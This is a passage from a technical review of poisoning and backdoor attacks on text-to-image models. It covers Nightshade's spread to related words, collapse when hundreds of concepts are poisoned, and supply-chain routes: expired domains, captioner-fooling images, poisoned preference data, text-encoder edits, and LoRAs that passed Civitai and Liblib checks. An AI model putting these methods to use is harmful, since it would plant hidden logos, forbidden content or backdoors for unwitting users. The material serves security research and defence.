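The cut-off for related words is 4.8. The 5% for distant concepts is within the normal range for unpoisoned models, so the poison affected about 70 concepts besides the target but not the other 1,929.

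The linear edit formula predicts this pattern because, for vectors of equal length, a shorter distance means a higher cosine and a larger shift. It may also explain why adding poison samples affects the neighbours more than the target. Going from 100 to 300 samples added 12 percentage points for the target but 33 for concepts at a distance of 6 to 9. At 100 samples, most pictures of the target were already wrong, while many of its neighbours had probably shifted partway but still passed the test.

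A user who finds that "dog" no longer works might try "puppy", "hound" or "canine" instead. These words mean nearly the same thing, so their vectors are close to that of "dog" and the poison affects them too. A word whose vector is far enough away to escape the poison usually doesn't mean "dog". Adding detail to the prompt doesn't help much either, since the attack still succeeded over 80% of the time in prompts of more than 30 words.

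### From a style to its painters

Distance between words in the text encoder's space doesn't explain all of the spread. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" with 200 samples, SDXL also drew the wrong thing for "a dragon", which is far from "fantasy art" in that space, and for "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist. It still drew Van Gogh's style correctly, which has little to do with fantasy art.

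They then tested this on 195 artists associated with 28 art styles. They poisoned a style such as cubism and prompted the model with "a painting by Picasso", without naming the style. With 100 poisoned samples, the success rate on artists' names was 77% to 81%, depending on the model. With 300, it was 96% to 99%.

The lower figures may overstate the effect, because even an unpoisoned model might produce an image in Picasso's style that CLIP doesn't label as cubist. The paper gives no result for unpoisoned models on this test. But the increase in these figures with the number of samples must come from the poison.

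Captions are one likely cause of this spread. A real caption for a piece of fantasy art may well mention a dragon or the artist, so training would change those words along with the target. A variant of the attack supports this. Shan and colleagues dropped the requirement that captions contain the target word, so more of them mentioned related words instead. With 100 samples, the success rate rose from 69% to 78% for concepts at a distance of 3 to 6 and from 22% to 32% for those at 6 to 9, while it fell by one point for the target itself.

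The other possibility is that training also changes the parts of the U-Net that draw dragons, whichever word the prompt uses for them. Cross-attention maps and success rates can't separate these two causes. One could distinguish them by removing every mention of dragons from the training captions and checking whether the prompt "a dragon" still fails.

### When the spread gives the poisoning away

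Bleed-through to other prompts helps an artist who wants unauthorised training to be costly, but it is a problem for an attacker who wants to pass on a tampered model unnoticed. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied such an attacker in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* and found that this spread made the attack less stealthy.

In their scenario, the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning run and wants one harmless prompt to produce a hateful meme while all others work normally. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 5 to 50 versions of a meme, each captioned "a photo of a cat". They then generated 100 pictures per prompt and compared them with the meme using BLIP, a network that relates images and text much as CLIP does. With 20 training images, the pictures for "cat" closely resembled the meme for all four memes they tried.

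The pictures for "dog", "truck" and "airplane" also came to resemble it. On 2,000 ordinary captions, the FID rose from 40.4 for the original model to 91.9 for the meme the model learned most readily. FID barely changes when the model draws only one word incorrectly, so a rise this large means the damage was widespread. Anyone who tried a few everyday prompts before using the model could notice the damage.

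To explain which words were affected most, Wu and colleagues measured how similar the unpoisoned model's pictures of two concepts were. They had it draw 100 pictures of each concept and averaged the BLIP similarity over all pairs. Even "cat" and "truck" scored 60%. The more similar a concept was to the target, the more its pictures resembled the meme, whether the target was "cat" or "dog". This measure could capture links that text distance misses, such as the one between dragons and fantasy art. But the evidence covers only four concepts, and neither study tested which measure predicts the spread better.

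Nightshade left distant words intact, but this attack also affected "truck". The most obvious difference is that Wu and colleagues mixed in no ordinary images. Their training resembles DreamBooth without the prior-preservation loss, with 40 passes over each of 20 pictures and nothing to preserve what the model drew for "truck". The wording may also have contributed, because the training captions and the test prompts all began with "a photo of a". It can't be the whole explanation, since the FID test still showed heavy damage with ordinary captions.

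The attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because more training images strengthen the effect on the target but also spread it further. In one series of runs, the FID was 46.8 with 5 images and 160.3 with 50. Wu and colleagues could limit the spread, but this weakened the attack. For the same meme, the FID fell back to 49.4, and similarity to the meme dropped by about 11 percentage points for "dog" and 5 for "cat".

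### Hundreds of poisoned words at once

Poisoning attacks on two different terms can both work in the same model. Shan and colleagues used 100 samples per term to make a model draw a cat for "dog" and use an impressionist style for "fantasy art". A prompt that contained both terms produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

Poisoning hundreds of words has a very different outcome. Shan and colleagues chose nouns at random, poisoned each with 100 samples, and tested SDXL on 20,000 everyday captions. The alignment score is the CLIP similarity between a picture and its prompt. The last column is calculated from the number of samples, assuming the update had 100,000 ordinary pairs.

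| Poisoned concepts | Alignment score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Poison as a share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 9% |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 20% |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 33% |
| A model that outputs random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 | – |

With 250 poisoned concepts, the model scored worse than AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017. With 500, it had gone over 90% of the way from a healthy model to random noise on both measures. Prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", produced pictures that looked like noise. (The FID for noise seems surprisingly low, given that Wu and colleagues measured 160 for a model that still drew recognisable memes. The alignment score is probably the safer guide.)

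Although each concept has only 100 poisoned samples, 500 concepts add up to 50,000 poisoned images. That is a third of all the data in the update, or half if the update had only 50,000 ordinary pairs. It is less surprising that a model gets worse when so much of its new training data is wrong than that 100 samples can affect a single word.

The small model trained from scratch is a harder test of the attack, because its million training pairs diluted the poison. With 500 poisoned concepts, about 5% of its training data was poison, and it scored 0.24 for alignment and 36.1 for FID. SDXL's scores were that bad only when about 20% of its data was poison. This comparison mixes two models and two kinds of training, but the small model's result shows that a model can lose much of its general ability even when about 95% of its training data is clean.

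Ordinary bleed-through may cause much of the damage. On average, 18 of the 2,000 concepts in the distance test lay within a distance of 6 from the target, and most of their pictures failed. If poisoned words were spread evenly among the 2,000, a typical word would have about one poisoned neighbour that close when 100 concepts are poisoned, two when 250 are, and four or five when 500 are. But words cluster, so some would have many more and others none.

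"Seashell" is one of the isolated words, which suggests that something more general also goes wrong. Shan and colleagues hypothesized that the poison damages coarse features that many subjects share, but left the cause to later work. A diffusion model first generates a rough form, such as a medium-sized animal, and later refines it into a dog. Poisoning "fantasy art" might slightly damage the way the model begins any artwork, and the damage from hundreds of such attacks would add up.

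### Alignment Difficulty

Ding and colleagues, a team that includes several of Nightshade's authors, call the collapse "implosion" and explain it with a simplified model of what cross-attention has to learn.

They represent all possible captions as a graph, a network of points joined by lines. Each point is one caption's vector, and the weight of each line shows how similar two captions are. A second graph does the same for images. Cross-attention then maps each caption point to a matching image point. The training pairs are the known matches, from which the model must infer the rest.

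Two patterns help the model learn which images go with which captions: a caption should be close in meaning to its image, and captions with similar meanings should have similar images. Poison breaks both. If "dog" is paired with a picture of a cat, the caption doesn't match the image, and "dog" and "puppy" now have very different pictures even though the words are close in meaning.

Alignment Difficulty, AD, measures how badly a training set T fits these expectations:

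AD(T) = (α / N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α) / N²) Σᵢ Σₖ | D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ) |

The training set has N pairs, where xᵢ is the vector of an image and yᵢ is the vector of its caption. D is a distance between 0 and 1, which Ding and colleagues compute from CLIP vectors. The first sum measures the mismatch between each image and its caption. The second compares every two pairs and grows when their captions are close but their images are not, or the reverse. The constant α sets the balance between the sums and is 0.8 in the main experiments.

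The formula depends only on the training data, so one can calculate AD before training. The idea is that a higher AD means the model has more to learn, and that beyond some point it fails.

Ding and colleagues derive that poisoning a single concept can raise AD by at most about α times the poison's share of the data. With 200 poisoned samples among 20,000, this limit is 0.008, compared with an AD of about 0.44 for clean data. For many concepts, they prove a theorem about an idealised case, in which two captions or two images are at distance 0 if they belong to the same concept and 1 if they don't. In that case, with a fixed number of samples per concept, at least one arrangement of the poison makes AD grow with the number of poisoned concepts. The theorem doesn't cover every arrangement or real distances.

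Ding and colleagues' explanation of how AD affects the pictures is conjecture. They suppose that when AD barely changes, the model learns the poisoned data as easily as clean data, so it draws the wrong thing for the poisoned word and the right thing for others. When AD is very high, they suppose that the model can no longer learn all the associations and instead produces weighted averages of conflicting images, which show nothing recognizable. They can't say at what value this happens, because it depends on the model.

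If half the pictures captioned "dog" show cats, a large enough diffusion model trained for long enough could draw dogs on some runs and cats on others, rather than averaging the two. The conjecture holds only if the network or the training run is too limited to learn this mixture, and AD doesn't measure that limit.

### How well the measure predicts collapse

To test this explanation, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, replacing some of the ordinary pairs with 40 poison samples per concept. They chose the poisoned concepts from the 500 most frequent nouns and tested the model on these and 500 other common nouns. They counted a picture as accurate if its CLIP score was above 0.236, a threshold that 90% of the unpoisoned model's pictures pass. The accuracy figures are for words that were not poisoned.

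| Poisoned concepts | AD, dirty-label | Accuracy, dirty-label | AD, clean-label | Accuracy, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.441 | 90.0% | 0.441 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 0.470 | 65.6% | 0.446 | 71.7% |
| 250 | 0.515 | 43.5% | 0.453 | 62.5% |
| 500 | 0.592 | 34.0% | 0.465 | 54.8% |

Within each type of poison, accuracy falls as AD rises. Accuracy was about the same for poisoned words (37.4% with 500 dirty-label concepts) as for other words. When so many attacks overlap, the choice of target words makes little difference.

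The relationship between AD and model performance does not hold across the two types of poison. Clean-label poison for 500 concepts has a slightly lower AD than dirty-label poison for 100 (0.465 against 0.470), but the model trained on it performs 11 percentage points worse. This is probably because AD is calculated from CLIP distances, and clean-label changes affect CLIP much less than Stable Diffusion's encoder. AD therefore underestimates how much these samples conflict with the model's other training.

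A more basic problem is that the amount of poison rises with the number of poisoned concepts. At 40 samples per concept, poisoning 100, 250 and 500 concepts means poisoning 8%, 20% and 40% of the data. The reported values for the first sum in AD fit a simple calculation that assigns a mismatch of 0.51 to every ordinary pair and about 0.98 to every dirty-label pair. The second sum, which is meant to measure how entangled the concepts are, fell slightly, from 0.149 to 0.144. AD in these experiments therefore mostly reflects the share of poisoned data.

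The results therefore also fit a simpler explanation, that general damage depends on the share of bad data, as Halder and colleagues found in language models. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned models support this explanation, since poisoning a single target word caused broad damage when all the fine-tuning data was poison. To separate the two explanations, one could spread the same 20,000 poison samples over 50 concepts in one model and 500 in another.

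The collapse itself is well supported, at least within this research group. It occurred with common words and with rarer ones (ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency), and in models that Ding and colleagues trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs. The next table compares four models under dirty-label poison by the share of their pictures that both fit the prompt and pass an automatic test of visual appeal.

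| Poisoned concepts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 89% | 88% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 18% | 50% | 52% |
| 250 | 42% | 17% | 46% | 47% |
| 500 | 36% | 12% | 38% | 48% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that versions 2.1 and SDXL are more vulnerable than 1.5, and suspect that those models' autoencoders handle unusual latents poorly. The difference is large for 2.1, many of whose pictures were a single block of colour. Yet 85% of its output at 100 concepts still passed the CLIP test, so that test can miss a lot. The conclusion holds for SDXL only at 100 concepts, since it did slightly better than 1.5 at 250 and 500.

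The size of the vocabulary seems to matter too. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, still drew two classes correctly 87% of the time when the other eight were poisoned. Ding and colleagues also updated a healthy model of ImageNet's 1,000 classes on 5,000 pairs from 100 of them. When all 100 were poisoned, so that every pair in the update was wrong, accuracy on the remaining 900 classes fell to 19%, compared with about 74% for the healthy model overall.

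The main experiments illustrated the collapse with the words "seashell" and "balloon", which were at least 4.8 away from every poisoned word. They count as unrelated by the usual cut-off, but bleed-through could still affect them. Shan and colleagues found that it was strong at distances of 3 to 6 and noticeable up to 9. With 500 words poisoned towards different meanings, bleed-through alone might leave "seashell" with no clear meaning.

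### Interference between many attackers

*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same collapse in models that many people modify and share. Each person may add backdoors without knowing about anyone else's. Because a backdoor needs a trigger, it shouldn't conflict with ordinary training as directly as Nightshade does, but several backdoors can conflict with each other.

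According to Wang and colleagues, this happens in two ways. First, if one attacker ties a concept to a bicycle and another ties it to a hat, training pulls the same weights in two directions, and the model may learn neither association properly. Second, when the attention maps of several altered concepts, which govern where each word acts in the picture, overlap, the concepts' features mix in the same region and the picture loses its layout. Wang and colleagues illustrate both effects and write them as a sum of competing adjustments to the attention maps, but they don't prove that these adjustments produce a collapse.

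Their benchmark simulates eight attackers who modify Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 to 500 pairs of source and destination concepts. Each attacker receives a separate set of pairs, so the benchmark doesn't cleanly test what happens when two attackers push the same word toward different concepts. The unmodified model drew 96% of ordinary LAION prompts correctly, as measured with CLIP. With Nightshade as the attack, that share fell to 81% at 50 pairs and 57% at 500.

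However, FID stayed close to 22, compared with 18.7 for the unmodified model, whereas it more than tripled in Shan and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues' models evidently still produced realistic pictures, though often of the wrong thing, so altering 500 concepts doesn't always reduce a model's output to noise. The amount of poison and the training settings may explain the difference.

Editing the cross-attention matrices directly did much more damage. Applying an existing method of this kind to 500 pairs reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts to 19% and raised FID to 81. The paper lists the same values for this method on all three of its datasets, so they probably come from a single measurement.

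Under the paper's own attack, which is designed to keep the added associations apart, the model retained 93% accuracy on ordinary LAION prompts with 500 pairs. If that result holds up, a model can learn hundreds of new associations without collapsing, and the number of altered concepts matters less than how much they conflict with one another and with the model's existing associations. The ImageNet results are harder to explain, because accuracy on ordinary prompts was 62% with 50 pairs and 90% with 500, whereas growing interference should lower accuracy as pairs are added.

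## How poison gets into open models

The poisoning experiments so far start with the poison already in the training data. Before an image gets there, a website hosts it, a dataset lists its address, a developer's program downloads it, and often another program writes a new caption for it. After training, people rate the model's pictures, fine-tune the model on datasets from strangers, and upload altered copies and adapters for others to use.

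An attacker can introduce poison at any of these points. Early in the chain, they control only a tiny share of a huge dataset but may affect every model trained on it. Later, they may supply an entire fine-tuning set or train the model themselves. This makes the attack much easier, but it only reaches people who download that dataset or model file.

### Web addresses that change hands

LAION's datasets list the web addresses and captions of images. They leave out the images themselves because these would fill several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. A developer downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years later, and has to trust that each address still leads to the picture its caption describes. For LAION-400M, an early LAION dataset, this means trusting the owners of 5.6 million domains.

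When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can buy it and decide what its URLs return. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over this way. The table shows three of the datasets, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Image-caption pairs | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
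|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |

An attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year by buying expired domains that host their images. Even new datasets contain such domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired when it was released.

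Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for a year without serving any images. Each month they saw at least seven near-complete downloads of LAION-2B-en and at least ten of LAION-400M. These counts are conservative because they assume that each download comes from a single internet address.

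They also checked whether somebody had already done this by searching LAION-400M and an older dataset for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. The closest match belonged to a domain dealer who returned an advertisement for every request. This is reasonable evidence that nobody had attacked those two datasets on a large scale by 2022, though they checked only a sample of the changed domains in LAION-400M.

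Carlini and colleagues then tested such an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended. Attacks meant to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen image succeeded over 90% of the time. Both tests concerned how a model classifies one particular picture, and neither involved training an image generator. Changing what a generator draws for "dog" is probably harder.

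The attacker can replace the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. To poison "dog", the attacker must replace the pictures at addresses whose captions mention dogs with pictures of cats. If "dog" is as common in LAION-400M as in LAION-Aesthetic, a random $1,000 worth of domains would hold about 200 such images, or 0.05% of all the dog pictures. To poison their small model, Shan and colleagues needed poison images equal to about 2% of the related correct images. Even all the expired domains together, with 0.71% of the images, would fall short.

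An attacker can do better by choosing domains based on the captions of their images. Images of a rare subject may be concentrated on a few sites, and the domain of one of them could expire. The attack therefore looks more practical against a rare concept than against "dog", but nobody has tested this on an image generator.

Dataset maintainers can protect against such replacements by listing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The download program then discards any file whose fingerprint doesn't match. According to Carlini and colleagues, six of the ten datasets adopted their recommended checks, but three large datasets released after their paper first appeared had none.

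Strict checks also discard a lot of harmless data, because a website may resize or re-encode its pictures. Nine months after the release of LAION-400M, about 183 million of its images, or 45%, had changed noticeably. A hash only shows that an image hasn't changed since somebody compiled the list, so it doesn't protect against someone who posts poisoned pictures beforehand, as artists who use Nightshade do.

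### Misleading the program that writes the captions

Most recent developers don't use the captions from the web at all, but recaption each image with a vision-language model.

In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 image models released between 2022 and 2024. They found no information on the training data or captions for three of them, SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX. Nine of the other ten were trained on images from the internet. In 2023 OpenAI reported that machine-written captions had significantly improved DALL-E 3, and every later model in the survey with documented captions used them too. All of these developers except OpenAI and Google used captioning models that anyone can download.

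Recaptioning defeats dirty-label poison. If an attacker posts a picture of a cat with the caption "a dog running on the beach", the captioning model labels it "cat". Recaptioning would also correct the captions of cat pictures on a domain the attacker bought. Clean-label poison survives because a Nightshade picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, and the captioning model also labels it "dog".

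Wu and colleagues found that an attacker can also get wrong captions into the data by making the captioning model generate them. They slightly alter a picture of, say, a statue so that the captioning model's image features resemble those of a cat. The model then captions the picture as a cat, though people still see a statue. The developer ends up with the same kind of mislabelled pair as in a dirty-label attack, although the attacker never supplied a caption.

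They first measured how often this fooled three open captioning models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. An attempt counted as a success only if the caption named the false subject, left out the real one and fitted a picture of the false subject better. The success rate was 71–73% on pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 89–93% on a collection of detailed photographs.

For the second stage, they fine-tuned three image models on 12,500 pairs, including 125 poison samples for each of 25 concepts. The table shows the share of pictures that CLIP, classifying among 100 concepts, did not assign to the concept in the prompt. The share was 9% for the unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1.

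| Model | Misled captioner | Ordinary dirty-label poison |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

These high rates partly reflect conditions that favoured the attacker. The experiment used only pictures that had already fooled the captioning model. At a 72% success rate, an attacker would need about 174 pictures to get 125 into the data. Poison also made up a quarter of the fine-tuning set. Ding and colleagues found that when a fifth of the data was dirty-label poison, even words that nobody had attacked failed more than half the time. Some of the wrong pictures in this experiment may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than the new associations. However, Wu and colleagues report that the pictures often showed the destination concept, such as sunflowers for "cow", which general damage wouldn't explain.

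With 25 poison samples per concept instead of 125, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 58% of the time, and with 50 it failed 82% of the time. A model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs failed 97% of the time with 500 poison samples per concept. The poison for all 25 concepts made up 2.5% of that model's training data.

The paper suggests that altered pictures make stronger poison than unaltered ones with the same wrong caption, because they produce a larger training error. The results support this for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not for the other two models, where the differences were one percentage point in either direction.

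An attacker who doesn't know which captioning model the developer uses has a harder task. Pictures made to fool one model fooled others less than 1% of the time. Pictures made to fool several image networks at once succeeded much more often, from 19% of the time on CogVLM to 81% on BLIP-3.

That version also fooled two commercial services, Microsoft's 42% of the time and Google's 45%. When Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 only on pictures that had fooled a service, the model drew the wrong thing 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The paper's headline figure of "over 73%" refers to these fine-tuning results. The tests covered four pairs of concepts. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft replied that in its assessment the work had no security impact.

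### Does clean-label poison work only on one model?

Wu and colleagues also argue that their method works against a wider range of models than Nightshade. They write that a clean-label attack such as Nightshade requires knowing how the image model's encoder works, and that poison computed for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models". They offer no experiment to support this, and Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade poison prepared with one model succeeded at least 72% of the time against each of the others they tried. The disagreement is odd because four of the six people who wrote the later paper also worked on Nightshade.

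Going by the published numbers, the claim is wrong for the models that Shan and colleagues tested, but it may be right for newer ones. Their tests didn't include FLUX or any other diffusion transformer, and an encoder that processes images differently might undo the effect. Pictures that mislead the captioning model don't have this weakness, because every encoder still processes a sunflower captioned "cow" as a sunflower. They depend on the captioning model instead, and the basic version of this attack transferred between captioning models far less well than Nightshade does between image models.

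### Datasets shared for fine-tuning

People who fine-tune a model at home often download a ready-made dataset from Hugging Face or Civitai, for example a few dozen pictures in one style. They have to trust the uploader, who can alter every picture in it. A poisoning rate of 100% is therefore realistic here, though it would not be for a web dataset.

The *Silent Branding Attack* puts a company's logo in pictures when the prompt doesn't ask for it. It relies on the same kind of overfitting that makes a DreamBooth model draw the sofa along with the dog. In a first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then added the toy to everything it drew, including "a cozy campfire scene". Because no word in the captions accounts for the toy, the model learns to include it in any picture.

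The attack blended eight invented logos into the pictures of two datasets, one of varied high-quality images and one of tarot cards. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which a detector found the logo.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Varied images | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

Even when every training picture contained the logo, fewer than half of the generated pictures did. That could still be enough for advertising. Similar attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX produced the logo in 24% to 45% of pictures.

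Linking the logo to one word takes far less poison. When the researchers added it only to pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5% of the dataset put the logo in 48.5% of the generated pictures for prompts about backpacks, about the same rate as poisoning the entire dataset without such a link. This fits the earlier findings on concept sparsity, because a logo linked to backpacks competes only with the clean pictures of backpacks rather than with all the clean pictures in the dataset.

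The effect can also spread from one model to another. When the researchers fine-tuned a second model on pictures from the first, it drew the logo too. Someone who shares pictures made with a poisoned model, or trains on them, may therefore pass the logo on without knowing.

People who looked through the altered pictures one at a time seldom noticed anything wrong. The repeated logo is easier to spot across a set, and GPT-4o could find it when given several pictures at once. Recaptioning might also help, though the paper didn't test it. If the new captions mention the logo, the model could learn to connect it with a word and become less likely to draw it unprompted.

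### Votes on which picture is better

After training on captions, many newer models go through a further stage in which people choose the better of two pictures for the same prompt, and the developer uses these choices to adjust the model. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 image models in *The Alignment Illusion* and found that all five with public technical reports since August 2025 used such preference training, among them Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Z-Image Turbo. None of the five documented models released up to May 2025 reported it.

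One common method first trains a reward model, a network that gives a picture x a score r(p, x) for how well it satisfies the prompt p. With x_w for the picture people preferred and x_l for the one they rejected, training lowers

L = −𝔼 [ log σ( r(p, x_w) − r(p, x_l) ) ]

where σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when preferred pictures score much higher than rejected ones. The image model then generates pictures, and training makes those with high scores more likely. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), leaves out the reward model and adjusts the image model directly on the pairs.

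Duan and colleagues propose an attack, BadReward, that poisons the image pairs used to train a reward model. For the prompt word "fruit", the attacker submits two pictures of fruit, one better than the other. The better picture contains no strawberries, but small pixel changes make an image encoder represent it as strawberries. People naturally choose the better picture, so the reward model, which uses that encoder, learns to give strawberries a high score when the prompt mentions fruit.

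Duan and colleagues trained SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 44,900 ordinary pairs with about 900 poisoned pairs (2%). They tried six combinations of a word and an added concept. The table shows four of them, with the share of pictures in which at least two of three AI judges found the added concept. GRPO is a form of training with a reward model.

| Word and added concept | SDXL before | DPO | GRPO | SD 3.5 before | DPO | GRPO |
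|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit, strawberry | 9% | 79% | 86% | 6% | 97% | 90% |
| CEO, bald | 5% | 54% | 63% | 9% | 92% | 65% |
| old, eyeglasses | 27% | 97% | 84% | 8% | 92% | 88% |
| cat, anime style | 4% | 83% | 53% | 0% | 16% | 2% |

This is a stricter test than the one in most Nightshade experiments, because the picture has to show what the attacker wanted. But the attacker's aim is more modest. A strawberry is a fruit and an old person may well wear glasses, so the model only has to draw one version of the concept more often, rather than replace dogs with cats.

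The attack failed with anime cats, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 had not drawn once in 256 pictures beforehand. Training with a reward model can only strengthen something the model already draws occasionally, and Duan and colleagues think this explains the failure. DPO trains directly on the submitted pictures, so it doesn't need the model to produce an example first, but it also had little success.

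They also tested Nightshade for comparison, which provides some evidence missing from the original experiments. In the same test, the added concept appeared in 44% to 91% of SDXL's pictures and 52% to 94% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. Nightshade can evidently make a model include a chosen concept when it draws a word, as well as ruin its pictures for that word, at least when the concept is compatible with the word.

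BadReward makes the demanding assumptions that the attacker knows which encoder the developer uses and can get altered pictures into the voting. Duan and colleagues state this access as a premise but don't demonstrate it. In the preference dataset they used, image models generated the pictures and people only scored them, so an ordinary voter couldn't have submitted one. An attacker could more plausibly publish a preference dataset that others then use.

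Some direct evidence supports the claim that people would choose the poisoned picture. In a small blind study of 120 pairs, annotators preferred the poisoned picture to the worse picture 92% of the time and flagged fewer than 1% of the poisoned pictures as suspicious.

Preference training can also weaken earlier poison. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw a particular politician for "joker", then ran clean preference training on varied joker prompts, and the association gradually faded. A developer can't count on this for every poisoned word, because the clean training here focused on the word under attack.

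### Altered text encoders and personalised models

Someone who uploads a finished model can change its weights directly, without getting anything into another person's training data. Everyone who downloads the file has to trust the uploader.

The text encoder is one part that people download separately. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three most popular text encoders on Civitai had about 115,000, 64,000 and 18,000 downloads.

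TWIST adds a rank-1 correction to one weight matrix in the text encoder, calculated to bring one word's vector close to another's. The rest of the model works as before, so a prompt containing the first word produces an image of what the second word means. The closed-form edits to cross-attention use the same principle one step later in the model. The first word can be a common one such as "dog" or, for a backdoor, an unusual character.

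Li and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Rickrolling retrains the text encoder on many captions. The personalisation attack fine-tunes the model on a few pictures, much as DreamBooth does, but ties those pictures to the attacker's trigger. EvilEdit calculates new cross-attention matrices. An attack counted as successful when an image classifier recognised the concept the attacker wanted the model to draw. The unaltered model had an FID of 23.8 on ordinary prompts.

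| Method | Training samples | Success rate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 635,561 | 90% | 24.8 |
| Personalisation | 5 | 75% | 28.5 |
| EvilEdit | none | 13% | 23.9 |
| TWIST | none | 91% | 24.2 |

An attacker who controls the training needs only five pictures to create a backdoor that works three times out of four. But personalisation also did the most damage to ordinary prompts, which is consistent with the broad side effects of fine-tuning on a handful of images.

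EvilEdit's low score is surprising, since Orgad and colleagues also edited cross-attention and changed the images for 88% of their edited prompts. Their edits mostly altered a detail such as a colour, whereas EvilEdit had to make the model draw a different object that a classifier could recognise. Even so, a gap this large suggests that EvilEdit's score depends heavily on the setup, and the score doesn't prove that cross-attention is a poor place for a backdoor.

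Li and colleagues cite a possible real case, in which another team found a model on Hugging Face that was highly likely to contain a backdoor. It had over 33,000 downloads in a month.

### Poisoned adapters

LoRAs are even more convenient carriers, because they are small and people collect and combine many of them. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen and colleagues trained LoRAs that reproduce a popular style but also have a hidden behavior. In one version, an ordinary word such as "sportswear" in the prompt makes the LoRA add a particular brand's logo. In another, a secret phrase makes it produce sexual or violent pictures that the hosting site forbids.

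With five base LoRAs, the logo appeared in 91% to 96% of pictures when the prompt contained both the ordinary word and the LoRA's own trigger word. The secret phrase worked in 85% to 100% of cases. In ordinary use, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 6% more pictures than with the harmless LoRA, and often in none. The logo attack was trained on fewer than 20 generated pictures.

Chen and colleagues had to control the training to get these results. When they only mixed poison into LoRA training data, as 10 of the 50 samples, the logo appeared in 6% of pictures with Nightshade's method and 7% with misleading captions, compared with 4% for the harmless LoRA. These older methods were at a disadvantage because they had so few poison samples and were not designed to insert logos. Still, the results suggest that including a stranger's pictures in a small training set is less dangerous than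 using a stranger's finished LoRA.

Lowering a LoRA's strength or merging it with others can weaken the hidden behaviour. For one style, the attack barely worked at half strength but succeeded more than 90% of the time at full strength in most scenarios. A related attack, which puts a fraudulent web link into pictures, still succeeded 74% to 98% of the time after the poisoned LoRA was merged with a harmless one of equal weight. When the harmless LoRA had one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one, success fell to between 22% and 75%, depending on which trigger words were in the prompt. That is well below the nearly 100% success that the paper's summary reports even after more than five rounds of remixing.

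Still, a poisoned LoRA can survive some merging, and people who download a merged model may not know which LoRAs went into it.

### What model-sharing sites check

Chen and colleagues uploaded poisoned LoRAs to Civitai and Liblib, a similar Chinese site. All of them passed the sites' checks and worked in the sites' online image generators. The researchers kept the uploads private, deleted them after the tests and reported the problem to the sites. They don't claim that poisoned LoRAs would also escape later scans or user complaints, and other users can't complain about a private upload.

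According to the paper, the two sites use automatic scanners and human reviewers to look for forbidden content in a LoRA's preview pictures. They also compare file hashes to catch people who repost someone else's work. Neither check examines what the weights do. The uploader chooses the previews, so they needn't show any hidden behaviour, and a newly trained LoRA has a new hash that won't match any earlier file.

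Safe file formats protect users from malicious code, but not from poisoned weights. Older model files often used Python's pickle format, which can run code on the user's computer as soon as the file is opened. The safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers and a description of their layout, so loading it can't run hidden code. But a LoRA that adds a logo to "sportswear" consists entirely of valid numbers, so it works just as well in a safetensors file, and a virus scanner won't detect it.

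If the developer of a well-known base model publishes its hash, users can compare it with the hash of their copy to confirm that they have the file the developer released. A new LoRA from a stranger has no trusted original to compare with, so a matching hash would only confirm that the user received the file the stranger uploaded.

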